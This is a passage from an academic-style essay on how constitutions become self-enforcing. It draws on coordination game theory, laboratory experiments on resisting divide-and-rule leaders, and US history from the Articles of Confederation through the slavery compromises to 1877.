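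Everyone can see whether an election takes place on time, so cancelling it can be the signal for a revolt. Voting also brings together what citizens know separately. Each citizen votes for the ruler if she received her share and against him if she did not, and everyone rebels if he loses and refuses to leave. The citizens can then secure as much as they could when everyone saw everything. Elections therefore serve a purpose that Przeworski's coin toss does not, since a coin toss provides no information about how the ruler has behaved.

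Elections can also prevent some unnecessary revolts. If citizens cannot always tell whether a dishonest ruler or a bad harvest caused their losses, they must sometimes revolt against a ruler who has done nothing wrong, or the threat of revolt won't keep rulers honest. With elections, a ruler can leave office after a bad result without any fighting.

Adding a few thousand votes is a less obvious violation than cancelling an election. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, shows that such subtle fraud can undermine the threat of joint resistance. Organizations that can observe and announce how unhappy people are may restore that threat. Marinov and Hyde (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argue that reputable foreign observers help citizens coordinate by reporting fraud, and that when observers certify a clean election, they discredit losers who still complain. The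 pattern of protests after elections is consistent with their argument.

Holding an election is no longer much evidence that a government is behaving well. Leventoğlu (2024) cites a tally in which more than 80 per cent of authoritarian regimes held elections for the legislature or the executive. Citizens in these countries need to know whether the votes were counted honestly, which is much harder to see than whether an election took place.

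### When people prefer different lines

Most early evidence for focal points came from games like Schelling's map, in which the players don't care where they meet. Enforcers, however, often care which limit they defend. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that even a tiny conflict of interest can make coordination much harder.

In one experiment, two players who could not communicate each chose X or Y, and earned money only if they made the same choice. When both players received $5 for matching on either letter, 76 per cent chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that matching on X gave one player $5 and the other $5.10, while matching on Y reversed the amounts. The matching rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins.

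Most players in this version chose the letter that paid their partner the extra ten cents, out of something like politeness, and so failed to match. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most chose the letter that favoured themselves, and the matching rate was 46 or 47 per cent. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reasoned only a few steps ahead about what their partner would do and did not reach an equilibrium. They also tried a version with Chicago skyscrapers in place of letters. The instructions asked people to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student.

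This is a serious problem for the theory. Both players were far better off matching on either letter than not matching, just as both of Hadfield and Weingast's buyers prefer a workable standard to disorder. Two provinces that would each benefit from any agreed cap on taxes could fail to defend one because the first prefers 10 per cent and the second prefers 12.

But nobody had told the players that X was the rule. They also had no history of choosing X together and no court to settle the matter. Levinson argues that an arrangement becomes more salient the longer it lasts and gradually crowds out the alternatives. The experiment therefore seems more worrying for a new constitution, or for a question that an old one does not answer, than for a limit that people have defended for generations.

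### Why an old text would still bind

A different objection, from Levinson, is that people may coordinate on a text while it serves their interests, but those with enough power could coordinate on something else when their interests change. He quotes another legal scholar, David Strauss, who wrote that "the text matters most for the least important questions". Levinson observes that the US Constitution is specific on many low-stakes matters, such as the minimum age of a president, and much vaguer on many high-stakes ones. Courts and politicians also tend to follow the text closely in minor disputes over the separation of powers, and to look beyond it when the stakes are high.

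This suggests that clarity may contribute less to compliance than it seems to. People may follow some rules because little is at stake, and may call a rule clear only when nobody has much reason to dispute it. In the example with five enforcers, the chance that each recognises a breach might fall from 0.95 to 0.7 once some of them stood to gain from reading the rule differently.

Levinson answers his own puzzle by arguing that people also come to depend on the rules. Political parties organize themselves around a federal system or a particular way of electing legislators, and would lose much of that investment if the rules changed. Interest groups that have built up legal expertise want courts to remain powerful. Some arrangements also create their own defenders, such as the American homeowners who defend the tax deduction for mortgage interest.

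He also lists the date on which a president's term ends among the low-stakes rules, comparing it to a rule of the road. The stakes may be low for most people, but the date matters a great deal to a president who wants to stay. The rule can still hold because everyone else knows exactly when the president should leave and most of them would rather not fight over it. Whether it holds depends on how much the potential enforcers would gain from reading it differently, and a ruler can raise that gain by paying some of them.

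Chafetz, responding to Levinson, argues that people accept the community's decisions partly because they feel morally obliged to, and not only out of material interest. This sense of obligation could help a constitution survive when interests shift. Levinson doubts that it is enough, because people who want to do the right thing may care more about the result than about the rule. Lincoln, for example, put saving the Union ahead of the constitutional limits on his power, and many people still think he was right.

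### Bad rules can hold too

A clear rule can coordinate people behind an unjust government as easily as behind a just one. If a dictator publishes precise orders and everyone expects the others to punish disobedience, those orders can be self-enforcing. Hadfield and Weingast criticize earlier models of law as coordination on this ground, because they think those models are compatible with "a consistent dictatorship". They answer that people will join in costly punishment only if the law protects them too, and that a law must therefore be general, stable and open to argument.

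A clear rule need not protect everyone. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that the law has to serve only those whose help is essential to enforcing it. Fearon's model has equilibria in which a few organized groups share the benefits and everyone else gets nothing, which he likens to dictatorships that depend on the army and large landowners. If the total is 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, the groups can make the ruler give up at most 90. Three groups can take 30 each if they are enough to remove him. If removing him takes nine, more groups have to benefit, but each gets only 10 if they share equally.

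Before the Civil War, American politicians tried to keep the numbers of slave and free states equal so that neither side could control the Senate. Anyone could count the states and see whether the balance held. Enslaved people had no part in enforcing the arrangement, and it helped protect the people who owned them.

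## How resisters come to expect one another to act

A merchant who sees that the king has broken a clear rule still has to guess what the other merchants will do. Some may not have heard about it. Others may be too frightened to act, or may be waiting to see what the first merchant does. A ruler can do much to keep the merchants unsure of one another.

### Public and private information

Suppose two army officers in different cities could stop a ruler who has begun arresting judges, only if both march on the capital on the same day. Each will march only if he is at least 95 per cent sure that the other will too. The first officer learns of the arrests and writes to the second, proposing Friday. One letter in ten gets lost, so he can be only 90 per cent sure that the second officer will receive his, and he will not march. The second officer could write back, but then he would be only 90 per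 cent sure that his reply had arrived.

Sending more letters does not help, because any plan the officers might follow has a last letter that affects whether its recipient marches. The sender of that letter can be at most 90 per cent sure that it arrived, so he does not march and the plan fails. If the two officers had heard the news in the same room, each would have seen the other hear it, and they could have immediately agreed on Friday.

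The political scientist Michael Chwe based a theory of public ceremonies on this difference between private and public information. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), he argued that a ceremony helps people coordinate because everyone in the audience can see that the others are watching too.

How much common knowledge matters depends on how sure people need to be that others will act. If the officers had needed to be only 80 per cent sure, a single letter would have been enough. In the game between a ruler and two groups, when the ruler took from both, each group only had to think that the other had a 1/6 chance of resisting, so even a rumour might have been enough. Common knowledge matters most when a failed attempt is much worse than doing nothing, and a ruler can create that situation by punishing failed rebels harshly.

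This may explain why a ruler would tolerate private grumbling but ban a small public meeting. Even if everyone already knows that he is corrupt, people who hear a speech about it in the main square learn that everyone around them knows it too, and that nobody walked away.

Cason and Mui extend this argument to nonpolitical gatherings. People who meet regularly in cafes, clubs or churches learn which of their neighbours would take a risk for somebody else. That knowledge could be useful if the ruler later tries to divide them, which may be why autocrats try to control even harmless associations.

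A ruler can also let people talk while monitoring what they say. By early 2012 the Chinese government had ordered microblog users to register their real names, using official documents, before posting. They could still write to one another, but the government could find out who had proposed what.

### Hidden discontent

People also hide what they think. A woman who hates the government but fears punishment may clap at its rallies, and her neighbours will then count her among its supporters. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and used it to explain why almost nobody foresaw the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe.

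Suppose ten people all want the government gone, but each will protest only if enough others already are. One will protest alone. Two will protest once two others are, and the remaining seven need three, four and so on up to nine. The first person protests, but nobody joins her because everyone else needs at least two others, so the government looks secure.

Now suppose that one of the two people who needed two others becomes angrier and needs only one. He joins the first protester. The other person who needed two then joins them, followed by the one who needed three, and so on until all ten are in the street. Only one person's feelings have changed, and nobody could have predicted the result by watching people's earlier behavior.

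These protesters don't need common knowledge, because they join one at a time and each only has to see that enough people are already there. The government therefore has good reason to clear the square before the third person arrives.

Kuran's explanation is hard to test because after any revolution we can say that people had been hiding their discontent, and after any quiet year that they were not discontented enough. Still, it gives a reason to be cautious about calling a government stable just because nobody is protesting.

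### Advancing by small steps

A ruler can also break the rules in steps that are too small to be worth resisting one at a time. In the earlier game, a group lost 6 from a transgression and 1 from resisting. Suppose the ruler instead takes 5.6 from each group in seven steps of 0.8. At each step, a group would have to give up 1 to save 0.8, so it is better off giving in even if it is certain that the other group would resist.

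If resisting the ruler's first step would prevent the rest, groups that foresaw the later steps would resist, since they would be giving up 1 to save 5.6. But each group would have to recognise the first step as part of a series, and expect the other to recognise this too, even though the ruler will naturally describe the step as an exception.

The groups may also be ready to resist at different steps. If A is ready at the third step and B at the fifth, A resists alone and loses, and may be unable to help when B acts. A bright-line rule helps by picking out one step at which everyone should act.

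### Acting on private evidence

Enforcers must also judge how strong the ruler is. Economists study this problem with "global games", in which each player has slightly different evidence about a situation that affects them all. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) starts from a simple version.

Each of a very large number of citizens decides whether to resist. A citizen who resists always loses c and gains 1 if the regime falls, so she ends up with 1 − c if it falls and −c if it survives. Anyone who stays at home gets 0. The regime falls if the share of citizens who resist is at least θ, the regime's strength.

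If θ is between 0 and 1 and is common knowledge, there are two equilibria. Either everyone resists and the regime falls, or nobody resists and it survives. The model gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

Now suppose that nobody knows θ exactly. Each citizen privately sees a signal equal to θ plus a small random error, and resists if her signal is below some cut-off. A citizen whose signal is exactly at the cut-off does not know whether most other people's signals are higher or lower than hers. When the signals are very precise, she should think that the share of citizens below the cut-off is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The chance that this share is at least θ is 1 − θ. At the cut-off she must be indifferent between resisting and staying at home, so

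1 − θ = c, which gives θ = 1 − c

The regime falls if the share of resisters needed to topple it is below 1 − c, and survives if that share is higher.

If c is 0.25, the threshold is 0.75. If citizens used a cut-off of 0.6 instead, a citizen with a signal of 0.6 would put the chance of success at 40 per cent and expect to gain 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 by resisting. People with slightly higher signals would also want to resist, so the cut-off would have to rise. With a cut-off of 0.8, the citizen at the cut-off would put the chance of success at 20 per cent and expect to lose 0.05 by resisting, so the cut-off would have to fall. It settles at 0.75, where the expected gain is zero. A regime that falls only if at least 80 per cent of citizens resist therefore survives, even though every citizen would be 0.75 better off if they all resisted.

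A ruler can protect himself by raising c. If heavier penalties double it to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.5, and a regime that 60 per cent of citizens could topple is now safe. He may never have to impose the penalties, because hardly anyone resists.

Near the threshold, a small change in the regime's strength greatly changes how many people resist. When c is 0.25, nearly everyone resists a regime of strength θ = 0.74, and almost nobody resists one of strength θ = 0.76. From the outside, such a shift would look much like one of Kuran's surprising revolutions, although here nobody has been pretending to support the government.

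The model has a single equilibrium only if private signals are precise enough compared with public information; otherwise, there can again be more than one. If public information leaves θ with a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors in the private signals must have a standard deviation of about 0.1 or less. If public information reduces the standard deviation of θ to 0.1, the limit for the private errors falls to about 0.025.

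Good public information about a ruler's weakness can lead to either resistance or inaction. Citizens may bring down a regime that would have survived if they had relied on private evidence. But they may also all stay at home under a regime that would otherwise have fallen, because each correctly expects the others to stay at home. They still need a rule or an announcement that leads them to expect one another to resist.

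Surviving one uprising can protect a ruler from the next, because everyone then knows that the regime's strength, θ, is above a certain level. Angeletos and colleagues show that, when citizens can attack repeatedly, there is always an equilibrium in which they never attack again after the first attack fails. If the largest attack possible in equilibrium has failed, another becomes possible only after citizens have gathered enough new private evidence. A regime's strength may therefore determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks.

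In the model, only those who resisted receive a reward. In a real uprising, people who stayed at home usually benefit too, so the model may overestimate how many will turn out. It also leaves out conversation among the citizens.

### A council that can judge the ruler

Myerson's account of the ruler's court centers on conversation, through which captains can learn that the ruler has cheated one of them and that the others know it too.

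In his numerical example, a ruler collects 90 per unit of time, a challenger arrives every five units on average, and fighting costs each captain 5. If the captains have no contact with one another, the ruler cannot credibly recruit anyone against rivals who have more than about 12 captains. This limit rises to about 16 if the captains meet at a court but can only refuse to fight for the ruler next time, and to about 38 if they can bring the ruler down immediately.

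The timing of their response matters a great deal. When every ruler has a court that can bring him down immediately, each recruits 30 captains and pays them a total of 75, leaving 15 for himself. Allowing for future income and the risk of losing a battle, this arrangement is worth 100 to him. If he stopped paying and the captains could only desert him at the next battle, he would keep all 90 until then. With a discount rate of 0.05 and challengers arriving at a rate of 0.2, that would be worth

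90/(0.05 + 0.2) = 360

A leader who could cheat his captains of their pay without facing an immediate challenge would do so, and captains who expected this would never join him. If the captains can provoke an immediate challenge, he gains nothing by cheating, and they can trust him to pay. So the captains have to expect one another to act both together and quickly.

Myerson thinks the same court could enforce a written constitution. Suppose a ruler promised, while recruiting his supporters, to obey the constitution. If he later breaks it, they may take this as a sign that he will break his promises to them too, even if none of them has lost anything yet.

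Once in power, a ruler has reason to keep his courtiers from uniting against him. Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their own courtiers, and Myerson suggests that an established tyrant can do this by spreading suspicion among them. He treats such tyrants as exceptions, because supporters who foresaw the terror would not have helped them to power. His argument also assumes that every regime eventually faces a challenger and needs people willing to fight for it. A ruler who expected no serious challenge would have much less reason to keep a court.

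Even an official who cannot block the ruler may help citizens by disagreeing in public. Gitmez and colleagues consider a version of their model in which either of two rulers can impose a bad policy alone. Citizens see what each ruler proposed, so they can consider any disagreement when deciding whether to revolt.

### Resistance in the laboratory

Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen (2020) point out in *Does the threat of overthrow discipline the elites?* that historians can observe a revolt much more easily than the threat of one. Researchers can create the threat in a laboratory and see what people do.

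Cason and Mui had people play Weingast's game for money in groups of one leader and two responders, with the same payoffs as in the earlier table. Their analysis covers 522 people, recruited at Monash University in Australia and Purdue University in the United States. The instructions used neutral words, so the leader chose one of four earnings tables and the responders chose X or Y.

In some sessions, the experimenters formed new groups at random in every round, which made each round close to a one-shot game. In others, a group stayed together for eight rounds, for fifty rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In some sessions of each kind, after seeing the leader's choice, the responders could also send each other a message indicating whether they intended to resist. The messages were not binding, and the leader could not see them.

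The table gives average rates after the first 20 rounds. Joint resistance means both responders resisted a leader who had taken from one and shared with the other.

| How long groups stayed together | Joint resistance without messages | Joint resistance with messages | Transgression without messages | Transgression with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
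| Eight rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Until the die came up 8 | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| Fifty rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |

A leader can get 6 by leaving both responders alone, so with these payoffs he should give up divide and rule once the chance of joint resistance is above 1/4. Divide and rule is worth about 7.4 to him when that chance is 7.1 per cent, and about 6.8 when it is 14.8 per cent. Its value falls below 6 only in the sessions that combined messages with an indefinite number of rounds, where the rate of joint resistance was 26.9 per cent and divide and rule was worth about 5.8.

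Leaders in those sessions still transgressed more than half the time, but many may have been right to. The 26.9 per cent figure is an unweighted average of six sessions, whose rates ranged from 8.9 to 57.1 per cent, and leaders had less reason to keep transgressing where resistance was strong. Over all rounds of these sessions, including the early ones, responders jointly resisted 103 of 509 such transgressions, or about 20 per cent. At that rate, divide and rule is worth about 6.4.

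Repetition alone did little to restrain leaders. In the sessions with the die, the chance of another round was always 7/8, far above the 1/4 that Weingast's trigger strategies require. Without messages, leaders still transgressed 87.9 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate in one-round games. Playing fifty rounds with the same people helped, but leaders still transgressed about two-thirds of the time.

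The responders coordinated much better when both were victims. In the first ten rounds, leaders who took from both met joint resistance 69 per cent of the time. Leaders soon learned to avoid this, and in 95.5 per cent of later transgressions they took from only one responder, as the theory would predict.

### What victims and beneficiaries told each other

A victim's promise to resist is weak evidence that they will, because every victim would like help from others. The same promise is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who benefits from the violation, because a selfish beneficiary has nothing to gain by pretending to be willing to resist.

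The messages had the expected effects. When only the victim signalled an intention to resist, both responders resisted in 25 out of 1,107 cases, or about 2 per cent. When only the beneficiary did, both resisted in 12 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on how long the groups stayed together. When both did, the rate was 48 to 70 per cent. Beneficiaries signalled that they would resist in about a third of all cases, so most victims learned not to expect help.

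Messages were also useful because a victim who knows she is alone can avoid a pointless sacrifice. Only one of the two responders resisted in 28 to 42 per cent of cases without messages, compared with 22 to 29 per cent with them. Messages in the current round also predicted resistance better than the responders' actions in the previous round did.

Free conversation helped much more than a choice between two signals. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui 2015) reports a later experiment in which responders could write to each other freely, and joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent. At that rate, divide and rule is worth only about 3.4 to the leader. Victims began writing sooner and with more energy, while beneficiaries more often proposed giving in. The improvement came less from giving people several chances to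 signal and mainly from letting them use their own words, perhaps because it is harder to take a bribe when the person it harms is explaining why you shouldn't.

Cason and Mui report that in 2010 Mary Rigdon and Doug Smith replicated the effect of messages in one-round games and found further evidence that some people will pay to stop a leader from exploiting someone else. Cason and Mui also ran a repeated version in which every player was a group making a joint decision. Groups resisted and transgressed at the same rates as individuals, and communication again helped. The group result matters for the theory because real enforcers are often parties, provinces or army units.

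The stakes were small. In the American sessions with messages and the die, players received a dollar for every ten points, so resisting cost ten cents, while someone who resists a real ruler may lose her job or her life. But nobody had told the players that taking another person's earnings broke a rule, and they had no constitution to coordinate around, so it is unclear whether real enforcers would do better or worse than the players did.

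### Retaliation and hidden identities

A beneficiary who resists also risks becoming the next victim. Cason and Mui looked at the eight-round games in which the leader transgressed in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, only the beneficiary resisted the first transgression, and the leader targeted the beneficiary next in eight. In another 13 games, both responders did, and the leader targeted the beneficiary next in ten.

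The leader largely got his way in these games, so we can't tell from them how often retaliation worked. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader tried divide and rule but later settled into leaving both responders alone. In 26 of those 30, a beneficiary had resisted before the leader gave up, though anyone who did so took a real risk.

To test whether this risk discouraged people from resisting, the experimenters ran more eight-round games in which they randomly swapped the two responders' labels every round. The leader could see that a beneficiary had resisted but could not tell in the next round which responder it had been. Beneficiaries resisted 30.2 per cent of the time, up from 12.8 per cent. Joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent, almost exactly the rate at which a leader should be indifferent between dividing the responders and leaving them alone. The responders could not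 send messages in these games, so hiding their identities from the leader was enough to produce the increase.

Messages can also help a leader who can read them. Cason and Mui (2007) found in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* that messages in one-round games raised the share of rounds without a transgression from 7 per cent to between 25 and 37 per cent, depending on whether players sent them before or after the leader moved. When leaders could see the messages, they used them to choose whom to target, and the responders sent different messages.

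Enforcers need a ruler to know that they are ready to resist, because otherwise the ruler has no reason to hold back. But a ruler who knows which of them are ready can target them individually. A secret strike ballot is one way to solve this problem. If a union announces that 85 per cent of its members voted to strike, the employer and all the members learn that most are ready, but the employer does not learn which ones to dismiss. Members may still vote to strike and then not take part, in the same way that many players promised to resist and then did not.

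### Whether the threat of overthrow restrains elites

People may not respond to a threat meant to restrain them, even when it is real. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues tested this with 378 people in groups of six. In each round, randomly paired players chose whether to claim a prize or concede it. If one claimed and the other conceded, the claimer got 10 and the other got 1. Otherwise both got nothing. A lottery had ranked the six players, and the computer highlighted the outcome in which the higher-ranked player claimed the prize. Following the ranking made the group richer, but most of the money went to the highest-ranked players.

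In some groups, players could give part of their earnings to their partner after each round. In some, players could also overthrow the ranking. If all three pairs failed to coordinate in the same round, a new lottery ranked everyone again. Low-ranked players could try to force this by refusing to concede, but they would lose their small payments in the meantime.

The threat of overthrow barely changed how much high-ranked players shared. They gave an average of 2.0 without it and 2.1 with it. Not sharing more was a mistake, because when sharing and overthrow were both possible, 93 per cent of groups overthrew the original ranking at least once. Players who started in the top half earned an average of 3.6 per round, compared with 4.6 when only sharing was possible.

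Some groups settled down in the second half of the experiment, after an overthrow had put generous players at the top. Those players had already been generous when they ranked lower, so they do not seem to have learned generosity from their predecessors' overthrow. The overthrows removed stingy elites but did not make the others more generous.

This fits poorly with the theory of self-enforcing constitutions, in which a ruler holds back because he can foresee the consequences of not doing so. But the high-ranked players had a coordination problem of their own. Three of them shared the top half of the ranking, and one who gave generously could still lose her place because the other two did not. No rule set how much they should give, so they also had to guess what would satisfy the others. A single ruler who faces a published limit on taxes has neither problem.

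## Keeping the stakes low enough that everyone complies

A ruler who faces a published limit and a united opposition may still break the limit if keeping it would ruin him. The same is true of anyone else who could overturn a constitution, such as an army, a province or a party that has just lost an election. Each compares what it gets by complying, C, with what it can expect from breaking the rules. If breaking them succeeds with probability s, and is worth S when it succeeds and F when it fails, a party complies when

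C ≥ sS + (1 − s)F

Clear rules and common knowledge help by reducing s, but this may not be enough if C is small too.

Suppose some landowners have lost an election. Living under the new government is worth 60 to them. A coup would have an even chance of success, and would be worth 100 to them if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Its expected value is 50, so they accept the result. Now suppose the government takes a third of what they have, which reduces the value of complying to 40. The coup is still worth 50, so they back it, although neither the risk of failure nor the punishment for it has changed. To deter them again by punishment alone, the government would have to make failure worth −20.

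Landowners may back a coup even if the government has no plan to take everything they own. If they think it will do so with probability r, complying is worth 60(1 − r) to them, which is less than the 50 they would get from a coup once r is above 1/6. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, call this the rationality of fear. They cite Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973 as cases in which high stakes led to coups.

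### What losers can look forward to

In Przeworski's coin-toss model, whether losers would rather wait than fight depends on the winner's share of the pie, x, and on the chance, e, that whoever is in office wins the next election. Suppose the pie is worth 1 in each period and the discount factor is 0.8, so having the whole pie forever is worth 5. A rebellion has a 40 per cent chance of winning all of it and otherwise leaves the rebels with nothing, so it is worth 2. Waiting is worth

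½ × [5 − (2x − 1)/(1 − 0.8(2e − 1))]

The table gives this value for four cases.

| Chance that the party in office wins again | Winner takes 70% | Winner takes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.30 | 2.10 |
| 90% | 1.94 | 1.39 |

Losers with an even chance of winning the next election will wait for it even if the winner takes 90 per cent of the pie. If the winner is 90 per cent likely to win again, the losers will rebel unless it takes 68 per cent or less. *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism* (Przeworski, Rivero and Xi, 2015) finds the same relationship in a fuller model. The more likely incumbents are to win, the less policy can change after an election if both sides are to respect the result. Przeworski also reports that democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature.

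A leader also needs a tolerable future if he is to accept losing an election. Apolte (2022) explains in *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders* that an incumbent may step down because he has a good chance of returning to office or will receive a generous pension. An incumbent who expects to go to prison has neither of these reasons to leave.

Przeworski argues that the two sides have a reason to hold elections even if the threat of rebellion could enforce a division of benefits based on their strength. No agreement can cover every future situation, so somebody has to decide the questions it leaves open, and a permanent ruler could use that power to weaken everyone else until the agreement was worthless. The parties therefore agree on what they can and take turns deciding the rest.

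He also thinks votes show each side how many people would fight for the other, which helps both see when a rebellion would fail. Votes are a less reliable guide when fighting depends on trained soldiers and expensive weapons, because a party with 60 per cent of the vote may still lose a fight to one with 40 per cent and the army.

Greater wealth may also reduce the temptation to fight. Apolte describes later work in which Przeworski and Jess Benhabib assumed that extra income matters less to people as they grow richer, while the value of democracy stays the same. Above some level of income, the poor would rather keep democracy than risk it for a larger share of wealth. But another economist showed that this result disappears under slightly different assumptions about how much the poor value income.

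### Three conditions for a lasting constitution

Mittal and Weingast treat high stakes as part of a broader theory of why constitutions last. Their "limit condition" is that a constitution must protect what matters most to those with the power to disrupt it. In the earlier example, a rule against confiscation could raise the value of complying back to 60, so the landowners would accept defeat again.

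The landowners will trust that rule only if they expect others to defend it. The "consensus condition" therefore requires that citizens have focal points for acting together against violations. Citizens will defend those focal points only if most citizens think the results are good.

Their third condition is "adaptive efficiency", the economist Douglass North's term for the ability to deal with new problems without abandoning the existing framework. A constitution that protects landowners may be stable until factory owners, whom it does not protect, become just as powerful.

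Levinson's doubt about courts applies to these protections too. If a majority wants to confiscate land, it may also want to abolish the court or legislative chamber that stands in its way. Mittal and Weingast think a court can survive partly because it usually follows public opinion. They acknowledge that the US Supreme Court sometimes departed from public opinion, and that the public retaliated when it did, as in the late 1860s and the mid-1930s. A popular court can protect rights, give citizens rulings to coordinate around and adapt old rules to new circumstances. But a court that needs public support will find it hardest to protect a group that most people dislike.

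### A centre strong enough to govern

They apply their theory mainly to the United States, whose first constitution worked badly. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, Congress could ask the thirteen states for money but could not make them pay. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes a government that struggled to repay its war debts, defend its western territory or make the states honour the peace treaty with Britain. Congress asked to levy a 5 per cent duty on imports, but this meant changing the Articles, which required every state to agree, and Rhode Island refused.

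Each state had reason to let the others pay. de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, model this as a prisoner's dilemma that n states play repeatedly. Every £1 a state contributes produces benefits worth £θ, which all the states share equally. If one state ever fails to pay, the others stop paying forever. With a discount factor of d, this threat can sustain cooperation among at most

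θ(1 − d)/(1 − dθ)

states. If θ is 1.2 and d is 0.8, the limit is six. Thirteen states would need a discount factor of at least 0.82, which is only slightly higher. Their number alone therefore need not have ruined the confederation. But the calculation assumes that every state can see which others have paid, and that all of them will let the common defence collapse because one did not.

Madison wrote that "distrust of the voluntary compliance of each other may prevent the compliance of any", even if all the states were inclined to comply. States in that position face a stag hunt, like the tenants in the rent strike.

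A central government can solve both problems by punishing states that do not pay. With thirteen states and the same payoffs, a state that withholds its contribution saves £1 and loses only about 9p in benefits. If the government catches half of those who withhold, a fine of about £1.82 cancels the expected gain. But a government that can collect this fine may also be able to collect it from states that have paid their contributions.

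De Figueiredo and Weingast describe this as two dilemmas that make each other worse. A weak centre can't stop member states from free-riding, while a strong one can take over their powers and property. How much it can take depends partly on the cost of leaving. If a state gains £0.20 a year from membership and leaving would cost it the equivalent of £0.50 a year, the centre can take almost £0.70 a year before the state would do better to leave. So the centre can take more from the states that would find it hardest to leave.

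Many Americans in the 1780s opposed a national tax for this reason. Federalists, who wanted a stronger central government, proposed one three times during the decade and failed each time. The Constitution of 1787 let the national government tax citizens and make laws that applied to them directly, but it listed that government's powers and left others to the states. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that the states could also use these limits to judge when to resist together.

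The new arrangement faced a test in the late 1790s, when President John Adams's administration tried to expand its powers and jailed newspaper editors who opposed it. The backlash helped Thomas Jefferson defeat Adams in 1800. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013), Mittal and Weingast conclude that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery.

Members can also resist a centre that lacks a democratic constitution. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, China's premier, Li Peng, tried to take back the provinces' power over taxes and spending. The governor of Guangdong refused at a meeting of provincial governors, and so many of the others took his side that Li gave way. Mao had twice succeeded in similar moves. De Figueiredo and Weingast think market reforms had since given the provinces more to defend. The meeting also let each governor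 see how the others reacted to the refusal.

### Slavery and the Senate

American slaveholders had much to lose from a strong national government. According to *Slavery and Just Compensation in American Constitutionalism*, slavery was the largest single investment in the country before the Civil War. In *Institutions and Political Commitment*, Weingast (2002) argues that the South would not have joined the Union unless the Constitution protected slavery.

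The protections for slavery included leaving property law to the states and requiring the return of people who escaped. The three-fifths clause counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slave states more power. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for property it takes, also lowered the stakes of politics by protecting property rights, including those in enslaved people.

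Weingast thinks these clauses were not enough, because an antislavery majority in Congress might have found a way around them. The balance of free and slave states protected the South more dependably, because with half the Senate it could veto national laws. There were eight states on each side by 1796. Northerners had little reason to attack slavery when they could expect to fail, so most left it alone.

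Missouri's application to join as a slave state in 1819 threatened to give the South the advantage. The House, where the North had a majority, voted to restrict slavery in Missouri. DeWitt and Schwartz report in *Congress, Constituents, and Compromise in Antebellum America* that the Senate rejected a ban on slavery after statehood by 22 votes to 16 and gradual emancipation by 31 to 7. Southern senators alone could not have supplied 31 votes, so the South had northern allies.

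The Compromise of 1820 settled the dispute by admitting Maine as a free state alongside Missouri. It also divided the remaining territories into free and slave areas and established that Congress would admit future states in pairs. Arkansas and Michigan joined in the 1830s, followed by Florida, Texas, Iowa and Wisconsin in the 1840s.

Some southerners wanted more than a veto in the Senate. Around 1830, politicians in South Carolina claimed that a state could nullify national laws within its borders, and the state used this doctrine to reject a tariff. If every state had been able to do this, the national government would have had as much trouble enforcing its laws as Congress had under the Articles of Confederation. President Andrew Jackson defeated the doctrine but reassured the South by building wide support for a national government that did little to regulate the economy and had no means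 of interfering with slavery.

This bargain became harder to maintain. Immigration made the North grow faster than the South, and the rising price of slaves made slavery unprofitable in the West, where the South needed new states. In 1850 Congress admitted California as a free state without a slave state to match it. Democratic leaders later tried and failed to restore the balance by admitting Kansas as a slave state. By 1859 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states.

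The South stayed in the Union for ten years after losing the balance between slave and free states, which is hard to explain on Weingast's account. Throughout those years, Democrats who depended on southern votes controlled the Senate, and they held the presidency from 1853. Slaveholders may have cared less about equal numbers than about having some reliable way to block an attack on slavery. Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860 gave the presidency to a party that opposed the spread of slavery.

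Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but he could not make that promise for later presidents. If each of the next four had a 5 per cent chance of attacking slavery, the chance that at least one would do so was about 19 per cent. The landowners in the earlier example would back a coup if they thought their chance of losing everything was above about 17 per cent, so even an honest promise from Lincoln could have failed to reassure slaveholders.

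Attempts at another compromise failed, and eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded in 1860 and 1861. In the four that stayed, enslaved people made up a smaller share of the population than in the Deep South, so slaveholders had less at stake. This fits the limit condition, although geography and the presence of Union troops also mattered.

### Who counts as an enforcer

The stability of the early United States depended on excluding enslaved people from politics. By 1860 there were nearly four million of them, and they had more to gain than anyone else from ending the arrangement. But they could not vote, and their owners used the law and violence to stop them from organising. White northerners and southerners could therefore settle their disputes without consulting them.

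People count as enforcers only if they can help make a transgression fail, however much they suffer from it. Calling a constitution self-enforcing therefore doesn't mean that it is good.

Mittal and Weingast write that self-enforcing democracy returned "for white males" after the Compromise of 1877. That bargain settled a disputed presidential election and led to the withdrawal of the last federal troops protecting Republican governments in the South. White southerners then took away most of the political rights that black men had won after the war. The new settlement was stable for much the same reason as the old one, because the people it harmed could not punish either side.

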